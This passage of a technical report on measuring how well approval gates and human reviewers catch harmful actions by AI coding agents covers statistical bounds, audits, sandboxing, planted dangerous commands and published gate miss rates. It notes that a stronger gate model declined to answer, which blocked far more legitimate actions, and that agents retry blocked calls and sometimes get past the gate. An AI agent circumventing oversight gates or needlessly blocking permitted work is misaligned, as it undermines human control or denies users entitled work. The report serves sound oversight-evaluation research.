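An exact limit is easy to derive. If the harm rate among approved actions were u, the chance of seeing no harm in n of them would be (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence:

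u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. For 97,000 approved actions the limit is 0.0031%, about a thirtieth of the harm rate in the running example. The would-be harm rate hardly improves:

| 95% upper limit, no recorded harm | 100,000 proposed actions | 1,000,000 proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate among approved actions | 0.0031% | 0.00031% |
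| Would-be harm rate | 3.09% | 3.03% |

Even if no harm is observed over a million proposed actions, it is therefore possible that all 30,000 refused actions would have been harmful. The miss rate for future actions could be anything from 0 to 100%, since p1 may be tiny but above zero while p0 is zero.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If an assessor can assume only that at least half of harms are detected, the limit on p1 doubles to 0.0062%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that other confidence levels require a different constant. The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, rounded, for 95% confidence, so 99% confidence requires about 4.6.

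### Checking a growing log

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. An approval log grows every day, and a team that wants to loosen approval may keep checking the log until the numbers look good.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by trial and error, shows how the required sample size depends on the number of failures seen. To establish with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, an evaluator needs 45 test episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. Showing with 95% confidence that p1 is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000, 47,000 or 63,000 approved actions, respectively.

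Suppose a team will certify the agent only if the first 30,000 approved actions cause no harm. If p1 is just above 0.01%, the team certifies wrongly about 5% of the time. Now suppose the team also allows itself to extend the test to 47,000 actions in total after one harm, and to 63,000 after two. Each sample size is correct on its own, but having three chances to certify raises the probability of wrongly certifying the agent to 9.4%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about tests of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. A rule designed to certify only after zero harms must be recalibrated if it can also certify after one or more.

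A confidence sequence solves the problem more generally. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them excludes the true value. An analyst can therefore check the log at any time and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that other researchers call these always-valid or anytime intervals.

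For a log checked once a month, it is enough to split the 5% chance of error between the checks. The analyst can allow the k-th check an error of 5%/(k(k + 1)), since these amounts add up to no more than 5% however many checks there are. At the twelfth check c is about 3.41, and the interval in the running example widens from 0.081%–3.187% to 0.063%–3.28%. This widening is small compared with the width that comes from the refused actions.

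Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, built such a sequence for AI agents. They bound the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Their method works like a bet against each candidate value u. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1 + λu after a session with no new kind of failure, and by 1 − λ(1 − u) after a session with one. If the true chance is u or more, the stake is not expected to grow, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once the stake reaches 20, the analyst can rule out u.

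The bet size λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the stake reaches 20 after about 3/u uneventful sessions, as in the rule of three, but one new kind of failure wipes out nearly all of it. With λ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes about twice as long, but such a failure removes about half the stake. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times so that nobody has to choose them.

They tried the method on about 5,000 real coding sessions, using a language model to identify failures and sorting them into 538 kinds. Resampling from these sessions, they needed 3,045 on average to certify that fewer than one in ten further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a fairly weak guarantee, although the bound was tighter than the standard alternatives. The method assumes that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises as testing reveals more, and they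 point out that no method would work if that chance could change arbitrarily between sessions. An assessor should therefore be wary of pooling sessions from before and after an update to the agent.

### Actions that come in sessions

The standard errors above treat the 100,000 actions as independent, but an agent's actions come in sessions. An agent that misunderstands a task may propose ten harmful commands in a row, and a reviewer who distrusts it may refuse them all.

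*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the usual correction from survey sampling, Kish's design effect:

1 + ρ × (average cluster size − 1).

The variance is multiplied by this factor, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose the log contains 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each and ρ is 0.1 for both harm and refusal. The factor is then 5.9, so the log's 100,000 actions give about as much information as 17,000 independent ones. The 95% interval for the would-be harm rate becomes 0.058% to 3.32%.

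An analyst can also estimate the correlation from the data using clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. If outcomes within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against intervals based on normal approximations, including clustered ones, when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. A long log does not fully avoid this problem when harm is rare. If all 97 harms came from five sessions, the estimate of p1 would depend on five events.

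When no harm has been recorded, the log cannot be used to estimate how strongly harms cluster, so the safest course is to count sessions rather than actions. If none of the 2,000 sessions contained harm from an approved action, then with 95% confidence at most 0.15% of sessions like these do. If sessions are of similar length, p1 is also at most about 0.15%. This limit is roughly fifty times the 0.0031% that results from treating the actions as independent.

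### Average harm in the worst tail

The 97 recorded harms might be 97 deleted scratch files or 97 deleted customer databases. To tell these apart, let the severity of an action be a number from 0, for no harm, to 1, for the worst damage the assessor considers. The scale needs a maximum because otherwise a single refused action could make the upper bound arbitrarily high. It also needs to measure how much worse one harm is than another. Anthropic's 10-point severity scale only ranks harms, so a 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a 5.

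Average severity is not enough, because a thousand harms of severity 0.001 add as much to it as one harm of severity 1. A percentile can be even less informative. In the running example, fewer than 5% of actions are harmful even if every refused action is counted as harmful, so the 95th percentile of severity is zero whether all or none of the refused actions are counted.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. With a fraction of 5%, it is the average severity of the worst 5,000 actions out of 100,000. Suppose all 97 recorded harms have severity 1. If all 3,000 refused actions were harmless, CVaR is 97/5,000, or about 0.02. If they all had severity 1, CVaR is 3,097/5,000, or about 0.62. Between the same two cases, the mean over all actions ranges only from 0.001 to 0.031.

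| Average severity of | All 97 recorded harms have severity 1 | 7 have severity 1 and 90 have severity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0.001 to 0.031 | 0.0002 to 0.030 |
| The worst 5% | 0.019 to 0.619 | 0.003 to 0.603 |
| The worst 1% | 0.097 to 1 | 0.016 to 1 |
| The worst 0.1% | 0.97 to 1 | 0.16 to 1 |

The choice of tail can change the conclusion. In the first column, the recorded harms alone nearly fill the worst 0.1%, so the refused actions have little effect on it. In the second column, most recorded harms are mild, and the refused actions could make the worst 0.1% about six times as bad.

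The general formula, for a tail share β and a loss L, is

CVaR = min over η of [η + E(max(L − η, 0)) / β].

The cutoff η separates the tail from the rest, and the expectation measures how far losses exceed it. If a share r of actions has severity 1 and the rest have severity 0, the expression in brackets is linear in η between 0 and 1. Its minimum is therefore at η = 0 or η = 1, and equals the smaller of r/β and 1.

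In this simple case, an assessor can get a confidence interval for the worst-5% average by dividing the limits for the would-be harm rate by 0.05. The interval of 0.081% to 3.187% becomes 0.016 to 0.64.

### Sharp bounds on tail risk

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, derives bounds on CVaR for more complicated cases. The paper concerns the losses of predictors, such as the squared error of a credit score, and Mansouri has not tested the method on AI agents. It makes three main assumptions:

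- The outcome is yes or no, and the loss lies between 0 and 1.
- Every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of having its outcome recorded.
- Hidden cases obey the odds limit Γ, which here applies in both directions.

Without some limit on the hidden cases, the recorded outcomes cannot determine which of two predictors is better. For example, suppose outcomes are recorded for 25% of cases, and half of those outcomes are 1. One predictor always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so both are wrong in half the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first predictor is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and its CVaR, the average error in the worst half of all cases, is 0.25. The second is wrong in 87.5% and has a CVaR of 1. If every hidden outcome is 1, these figures swap.

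A limit on the odds does not necessarily settle the ranking. With Γ = 2, the share of hidden outcomes equal to 1 can be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The two CVaRs are 0.75 and 1 at one extreme, and the values swap at the other.

The hidden outcomes affect both the cutoff η and the losses beyond it, but Mansouri shows that one hidden distribution is worst at every cutoff. For any case, the analyst knows what the loss would be if the outcome were 0 and if it were 1. The worst distribution gives the outcome with the larger loss as much probability as Γ allows. Raising the cutoff can make the two excess losses equal but can never reverse their order, so the same distribution remains the worst and the analyst only has to search for the best cutoff. Giving the outcome with the smaller loss as much probability as Γ allows produces the lower bound. Mixtures of the two distributions give every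 value in between, so the bounds are sharp.

The theorem also covers harmful actions if the recorded features determine how severe a harm would be. Suppose harmful deletions have severity 1, other harms have severity 0.2, and Γ is 20 within each type. The average severity of the worst 5% in the running example is then between 0.011 and 0.155. The worst-case upper limit for the same severities is about 0.52. As with the earlier limits, the assessor must group inputs that a gate always refuses with similar ones that it sometimes approves.

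To allow for sampling error, Mansouri widens the estimated bounds at both ends by a calculated margin. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the widened interval, called a certificate, contains the whole sharp interval for every predictor in a chosen class at once. An analyst can therefore pick a predictor from that class after seeing the data, and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers one tail share and one value of Γ, and it requires valid limits on the errors of the models used to estimate the bounds.

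The margin is proportional to 1/β, so a 5% tail multiplies every estimation error by 20. For 100,000 records split into two halves, with 95% confidence and a 5% tail, one term of Mansouri's formula is at least 2.5. Losses run from 0 to 1, so the certificate would not rule out any possible value. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 66 million records even in the most favourable case. Mansouri's simulations test a simpler certificate that uses the true outcome rates among recorded cases. For a 25% tail, its average width fell from 0.614 with 1,000 records to 0.147 with 100,000, while the sharp interval's width stayed at 0.095. The certificate contained the sharp interval every time.

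Mansouri also hid some outcomes of 53,367 loans whose repayment was known, making the true Γ equal to 3. The experiment did this 20 times, each time comparing three predictors by their worst-5% loss, giving 60 pairs in total. With Γ set to 3, the estimated intervals put 37 pairs in the correct order and left 23 undecided. With Γ set to 1, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random, the method ranked every pair but got 16 of 120 wrong across the 5% and 10% tails. The intervals had no margin for sampling error, and even with the correct Γ, each predictor's interval contained its true tail loss in only 11 to 14 of the 20 repetitions. Widening the intervals by a rough amount, based on variation between parts of the data, raised that to 19 or 20.

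A low tail loss does not make a predictor useful. Mansouri also assessed predictors on a larger set of 390,644 applications, which includes these loans and rejected applications. Predicting a 50% chance of default for everyone always gives a squared error of exactly 0.25, so its CVaR is also 0.25 and is known without any repayment data. The best fitted model had a higher estimated worst-5% loss, 0.733, even though it distinguished some good borrowers from bad ones.

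## Finding out what refused actions would have done

None of the bounds so far uses information about whether the 3,000 refused actions in the running example would have been harmful. An assessor can also choose some of these actions and find out whether each would have caused harm, which is called an audit.

In many fields the missing outcome exists somewhere. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not know what happened to patients who got later care elsewhere, but can find out by linking records. A refused command has no such record, so the assessor has to judge what it would have done, run it somewhere safe, or run it for real. Instead of studying the refused actions, the assessor can also test the overseer with actions already known to be dangerous.

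| Method | What it measures | Cost and risk | Assumption that replaces the missing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of refused actions | Share of them that an expert judges harmful | Expert time, no damage | The expert is right about what would have happened |
| Running them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system | Their effects inside the copy | Engineering work, little damage if nothing leaves the copy | The real system would have reacted in the same way |
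| Letting a random few reversible ones run | The harm they actually cause | Some real damage | Someone notices the harm, and it really is reversible |
| Planting known dangerous actions | Share of them that the overseer approves | Reviewers' time, no damage if planted actions never run | The overseer misses natural harmful actions equally often |

None of these estimates is valid if the system behaves differently during an audit.

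### A random audit

Suppose the assessor picks 300 of the 3,000 refused actions at random, learns what each would have done, and finds that 6 would have been harmful. That is 2%, which suggests that about 60 of the 3,000 would have been. The would-be harm rate is then 157 in 100,000, or 0.157%, and the miss rate is 97/157, or 62%.

With 6 harmful actions among the 300 audited, the standard exact 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.74% to 4.3%, or 22 to 129 of the 3,000 actions. The interval is slightly too wide because it ignores that the audit covered a tenth of the pool. The table compares this audit with one in which the assessor chose the 300 actions by hand and found the same 6 harmful ones.

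| Evidence about the refused actions | Would-be harm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097% to 3.097% | 3.1% to 100% |
| 300 chosen by hand, 6 harmful | 0.103% to 2.803% | 3.5% to 94% |
| 300 chosen at random, 6 harmful | 0.119% to 0.226% (95% confidence) | 43% to 82% (95% confidence) |

The hand-picked audit reveals the outcomes of 300 of the 3,000 refused actions. Any number of the other 2,700 could be harmful, so the audit removes exactly a tenth of the uncertainty. The random audit of the same size removes about 96% of it, because random selection lets the assessor use the audited actions to estimate the harm rate among the rest.

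An engineer who picked the 300 worst-looking commands could reasonably argue that the other 2,700 should be safer. If at most 2% of those were harmful, that would be at most 54 commands, and the upper end would fall to 0.157%. But this argument depends on the engineer's sense of what looks dangerous, which the audit did not test. Insurers have the same problem when they look for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can mislead an insurer about what fraud looks like, and recommends choosing some claims at random.

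A random audit needs no assumption about why the overseer refused actions. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) treats its data as fixed for this reason, so the only randomness in its guarantee comes from its procedure. The audit also settles the earlier dispute over whether the would-be harm rate is below 0.5%. That claim fails only if at least 403 refused actions were harmful, and the audit puts the number at 129 or fewer.

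A much smaller audit could have supported that claim. If 403 of the 3,000 actions were harmful, a random sample of 21 would all turn out harmless less than 5% of the time, so 21 harmless results are enough to rule out 403 or more harmful actions with 95% confidence. But to show with the same confidence that fewer than three were harmful, the assessor would have to audit a random 1,895 and find them all harmless.

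Choosing which action to inspect next based on earlier results does not get around this. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) considers any procedure that inspects items one at a time and finds no harmful ones. If the only harmful items are ones it never inspects, the procedure goes through the same steps as it would if there were none. An assessor with good reason to suspect particular actions could find harm sooner, but could not use that suspicion to certify the rest.

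### When some actions are more likely to be audited

The assessor may still want to look harder at the most worrying refusals. This works if every refused action has a known chance π of selection, above zero, and each harmful one counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimated harmful refused actions = sum of 1/π over the harmful actions found.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The total is correct on average because each harmful action adds 1/π to it with probability π, and so contributes 1 on average.

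Suppose the assessor gives each of the 500 most worrying refusals a 40% chance of being audited and each of the other 2,500 a 4% chance, which again gives about 300 audits. If 5 audited actions in the first group and 1 in the second prove harmful, the estimate is 5/0.4 + 1/0.04 = 37.5 harmful actions among all the refusals. The would-be harm rate is about 0.135% and the miss rate 72%. Ignoring the unequal chances would give 60 harmful actions, as before, which is too many because the assessor deliberately oversampled actions that were likely to be harmful.

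Two thirds of the 37.5 comes from one of the less worrying actions. If the audit had found no harm among them, the estimate would have been 12.5, and if it had found two harmful ones, 62.5. Giving a group a low audit chance saves work, but it makes the estimate unstable if that group contains any harmful actions.

The payments company Stripe uses such weights to estimate how much fraud its blocking model catches. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains the method with invented numbers. A model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and Stripe lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so the flagged payments included about 80,000 frauds. The payments the model did not flag included another 10,000. The model therefore misses about 10,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 11%.

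Manapat then recommends varying the chance of letting a payment through according to its score. Payments just above the blocking threshold should get through fairly often, because the model's predictions are least certain there, while those with the highest scores should get through perhaps one time in 1,000 or 10,000.

A cheap model can do part of the labelling. In the method of Candès and colleagues, experts label a random sample, and the weighted results give an upper limit on how often the model is wrong when it is confident. That limit is used to choose a confidence threshold, and experts label every case where the model's confidence falls below it. With high probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays below a chosen level. For rare harms that level has to be very low, because even 1% of 3,000 labels is 30 wrong labels, half the number of harmful actions estimated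 from the random audit.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that companies could use to keep auditing an automated gate over months of use. An expert checks every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when a routine check finds one. Over time, the share of errors that escape the expert settles near a target.

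The guarantee holds however the decisions arise, but it is weak when errors are rare. The share's distance from the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the step size and γ the spot-check probability. With a step size of 0.1 and a spot-check probability of 5%, the bound is 30 divided by the expected number of errors. For 3,000 errors the share is within one percentage point of the target, but for 100, about as many as the harmful approvals in the running example, it could be off by 30 points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a different error measure for cases with few errors.

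### Which refused actions to audit first

If money for audits is short, Mansouri recommends auditing first where the ambiguity removed per unit of cost is largest. For a single refused action, that is

(range of harm probabilities still possible) × (difference in severity between harm and no harm) / (cost of the audit).

The assessor can calculate this before seeing any result. Mansouri derived the rule for bounds on tail risk and proved that, for a fixed predictor and loss cutoff, following this order reaches any desired level of ambiguity at the lowest cost.

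In the running example, suppose a harmful deletion has severity 1 and any other harm 0.2, and that auditing a deletion costs ten times as much because someone has to restore a copy of the data. If refused actions are 1 to 20 times as risky as approved ones of the same type, the harm rate is between 2% and 40% for refused deletions and between 0.06% and 1.2% for other refused actions. Auditing deletions then removes about 17 times as much ambiguity per unit of cost, so they come first. With no assumption about risk, both rates can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Auditing the other actions then removes twice as much ambiguity per unit of cost, so they come first instead. If the assumed limits on risk are wrong, the rule can therefore put the audits in the wrong order.

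Mansouri tested the rule on the loans from the earlier tail-risk experiment, with about 55% of the outcomes hidden. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

This result is compatible with the argument for random audits, because Mansouri treats each recovered outcome as information about that case only and keeps the original limits for the rest. Counted this way, recovering a random 16% of the missing outcomes can narrow the gap between the limits by only 16%, just as recovering the hand-picked tenth narrowed it by a tenth. Mansouri notes that known randomisation can identify more, and the 300 random audits above show how much more.

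An assessor can combine the two ideas by using the rule to decide which kinds of refused action to audit with higher probability, keeping every probability above zero, and weighting the results.

### Expert review

Having an expert read the refused actions is the cheapest kind of audit, and Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. When harm is rare, even small errors can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the expert recognises 90% of harmful refused actions but also calls 1% of harmless ones harmful. If the expert flags 2% of the sample, the formula used earlier for a proxy gives p0 = (2% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or about 1.1%. This correction lowers the estimated number of harmful refused actions from 60 to 34 and raises the estimated miss rate from 62% to 74%.

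The assessor can estimate the expert's error rates by mixing in approved actions with known outcomes, without telling the expert which they are. The estimates are imperfect because approved actions may be easier to judge than refused ones.

Some of what the expert needs may be missing from the log. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded what three coding agents proposed on tasks with a defined list of permitted targets. Of the 143 proposed actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. A typical rule was that the agent could delete only the user's own files. An expert auditing such a log would have to ask the user about the rule.

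An expert who reads only the text of a command may also be unable to tell what it would have done. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same command deletes disposable files in one workspace and the source code with its entire history in another.

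### Running refused actions in a sandbox

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a gate called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment), runs the command there, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

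Caper's test set had 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command called a tool that destroyed something, each paired with a version whose tool was harmless. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Gates that judged only text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. Having a model predict the effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both. An auditor should therefore prefer observing an action's effects to having a model predict them.

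This kind of gate also reduces the selective labels problem. A blocked command has already run in the container, so its local effects can be logged alongside those of approved commands, and the assessor no longer has to treat every refusal as a missing outcome.

Effects outside the container are still unknown. Caper disables the network because no rollback can recall data that has left, so it can record an attempt to send a file but not what the recipient would have done with it. A command may also make a change that causes damage only at the next installation or restart. To test a refused command weeks later, or to rerun the rest of the session, an auditor needs a copy of the workspace as it was when the command was refused.

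### Letting a random few run

Running a refused action for real gives the most direct evidence, but it is the only method here that deliberately causes harm. Manapat describes a risk team deliberately allowing, say, $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation. Stripe can put a price on a fraudulent payment, but few companies could put one on a deleted customer database. Only reversible actions are therefore candidates for this method.

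This limits what the method can identify. Suppose 2,400 of the 3,000 refused actions are reversible, and the company lets a random 240 of them run. If 5 are harmful, about 50 of the 2,400 would have been harmful. The other 600, which are irreversible, might all be harmless or all be harmful, so the would-be harm rate is between 0.147% and 0.747% even before allowing for sampling error. The company needs another method for the irreversible actions, which probably worry it most.

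The company also has to wait for the results. Cardholders can take weeks to dispute a payment, so Stripe waits about 60 days before using the results. Damage caused by an agent may take longer to discover.

Lenders occasionally run this experiment by approving some loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from such loans, which it describes as very rare in research on rejected applicants, to check how well different methods work on the whole population of applicants. It finds that testing on previously accepted customers, as most studies do, is misleading.

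Some automated gates may already be running a small version of the experiment by accident. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's gate three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16. If a gate randomly approves an input a quarter of the time, each harmful approval of that input represents four harmful proposals, and the assessor can weight it as in a designed audit. This only helps with borderline inputs, and the assessor has to estimate their chances of approval by resubmitting them to the same version of the gate.

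### Planting dangerous commands

Anthropic measured the overseer directly by planting dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated gate.

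The published totals are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the gate missed 11%. The table also shows that blocking a command if either objected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 stopped by the gate alone. The 110 commands that both let through are slightly more than the 100 we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

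Dividing the 97 harmful approvals in the running example by a known miss rate gives the number of harmful proposals. If the reviewers missed 86.4% of harmful actions, there were about 112 harmful proposals. About 15 of the 3,000 refused actions would then have been harmful, and the would-be harm rate would be 0.112%. The testers' block rates of 17% early in a session and 5% late in a session would imply 117 and 102 harmful proposals, respectively.

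The estimate barely changes because the miss rate is so high. When an overseer approves nearly everything, few harmful actions are among the refusals. The estimate is much more sensitive for a good overseer, since the implied number of harmful proposals doubles if the miss rate is 5% instead of 10%.

An assessor can check the borrowed rate with a random audit. If only 15 of the 3,000 refused actions were harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain 1.5 of them on average, and six or more only about 0.2% of the time. An assessor who found six, as in the audit above, should conclude that these reviewers catch natural harm at a higher rate than the testers caught planted harm.

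### Whether planted commands resemble natural ones

Developers reviewing their own agent's work know more than the testers did and also have more to lose, so they would probably do better.

Survey evidence suggests the difference may not be large. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others. However, the type of action they approved this way may have been harmless, such as reading files, and the survey did not measure how many dangerous commands developers missed.

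The commands themselves have the opposite effect, because a clearly dangerous command that replaces whatever the agent was about to do is probably easier to spot than a natural mistake, which usually grows out of the user's request. When Anthropic examined the real dangerous actions its gate had missed, the gate had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a pull request to be cleaned up has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the branch's history. The overseer has no similar reason to think the user agreed to a planted command unrelated to the task.

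The gate's measured miss rate depends heavily on where the test cases come from. In Anthropic's first published tests, the gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on a later set of synthetic attacks is not the rate on real traffic.

Independent tests with ambiguous requests found much higher miss rates than Anthropic's 17%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up branches, in which the request left the exact target or the risk unclear. The gate missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reach the gate's model. The model still missed 70% of the actions that went too far among those it did evaluate. Ji and colleagues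 attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different mix of tasks and do not consider the two figures contradictory.

Yang and colleagues tested newer software on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%), and OpenAI Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). Each gate judged actions proposed by its own agent, so these figures can't be used to rank the gates.

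The miss rates are high partly because the overseer lacks information. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the miss rates on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. A miss rate therefore depends on how users write their requests as well as on the overseer. It should also be reported with a false-alarm rate. Replacing the model in Claude Code's gate with a stronger one cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because the new model declined to answer at the gate's second stage, which the software treats as a block. The number of legitimate actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

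### The 52 real actions

The 52 actions behind the 17% figure have the advantage that an agent proposed them during real work, but the sample is small. About nine misses in 52 give a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%, which corresponds to about 320 to 1,180 harmful proposals in the running example.

How the actions were selected matters more. Every action in the set was either denied or flagged later, so the set excludes harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed. The gate may well miss the same kinds of harm that people miss, in which case its true miss rate is above 17%.

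We can bound the effect the same way as for refused actions. Let u be the share of harmful proposals that nobody notices. We can't estimate u from the set. The gate's miss rate on these proposals could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall miss rate is between 0.17 × (1 − u) and 0.17 × (1 − u) + u. That range is 15% to 25% if a tenth of harmful proposals go unnoticed, and 8.5% to 58.5% if half do.

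The set is also unsuitable for comparing the gate with people. Some actions are in it because a person refused them, so people would look better on it than they are. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the gate's first stage and to decide what information the gate should see. A gate tends to perform better on cases that guided its design than on new ones.

The choice of test makes an enormous difference to the running example. The table takes each measured miss rate in turn and applies it to the 97 harmful approvals:

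| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Implied harmful proposals | Would-be harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 102 | 0.102% |
| Testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 112 | 0.112% |
| Testers, early in a session | 83% | 117 | 0.117% |
| Gate, ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 179 | 0.179% |
| Gate, 52 real actions | 17% | 571 | 0.571% |
| Gate, planted commands | 11% | 880 | 0.880% |

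An assessor should not use the gate's rows for a human overseer, or a human overseer's rows for the gate. Even for the gate alone, the estimate varies about fivefold depending on which harmful actions were used to test the gate.

A better test set would start from a random sample of everything the agent proposed, and experts would examine approved actions as closely as refused ones. This takes a lot of expert time because harm is so rare among approved actions. At the running example's rate of 0.1%, experts would have to examine about 52,000 approved actions to find 52 harmful ones. Sampling riskier kinds of action more often, and weighting the results to compensate, would considerably reduce the number of actions they have to examine.

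## Assessing agents that act in many steps

The bounds and audits described so far treat each proposed action separately. But an agent works through a task in steps, and a refusal changes what it does next. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's gate blocks an action, the agent takes a different approach. The overseer's decisions therefore influence which actions appear in the approval log.

Agents often retry a call that a gate has blocked. In the experiments in *LEANGUARD* (2026), when the gate gave no feedback, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the gate gave feedback on the refusal, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, or about 1.4 per action. Across all the models tested, feedback also raised the share of refused actions that agents later got past the gate, for example by first obtaining a confirmation,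 from 5.5% to 9.1%.

If the agent in the running example made 1.9 attempts per action, its 3,000 refused proposals would represent only about 1,600 distinct actions. An overseer who approved the first attempt at an action would never have seen the others. Repeated attempts are one reason the would-be harm rate can't be used to predict how much harm the agent would do without an overseer.

### Bounds for whole episodes

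An episode is one complete run of an agent, such as a coding session. Suppose an assessor wants to know what share of episodes would include harm if nobody refused anything. If the overseer refuses 3% of actions, independently at each step, the chance that a 50-step episode contains at least one refusal is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The log does not show how episodes containing a refusal would have continued without it. The worst-case interval for episode harm can therefore be as much as 78 percentage points wide, compared with 3 points for single actions.

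Suppose the 100,000 actions in the running example come from 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and that both harm and refusals are independent from step to step. Harm occurs before any refusal in about 2.5% of sessions. A refusal comes first in another 77%, and without it those sessions might or might not have had harm. If no actions were refused, the share of sessions with harm would therefore be between 2.5% and 79%. Roughly half of the 97 recorded harms came after a refusal and do not raise the lower bound, because the agent might have acted differently without that refusal.

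Real refusals are unlikely to be independent. The 3,000 refusals could all fall in 60 of the 2,000 sessions, which would make the interval at most three percentage points wide, or they could be spread over every session. In *AGENT-RISK*, a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) logged 600 episodes of up to 40 steps and worked out which steps a proposed gate would have blocked. It would have blocked the first step in 23% of episodes and at least one step in 43%. If every step had independently had a 23% chance of being blocked, almost every episode would have contained a blocked step. An assessor should therefore count the episodes that contain a refusal instead of calculating their number from the refusal rate.

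Statisticians have a general theory of bounds for sequences of decisions, developed mostly for medical treatment. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) starts from the last decision. For each possible state and treatment, it finds the best and worst expected outcomes that fit the data, then uses those values to do the same for the previous decision. If the data never contain a treatment in some state, any permitted next state could follow, so the bounds widen.

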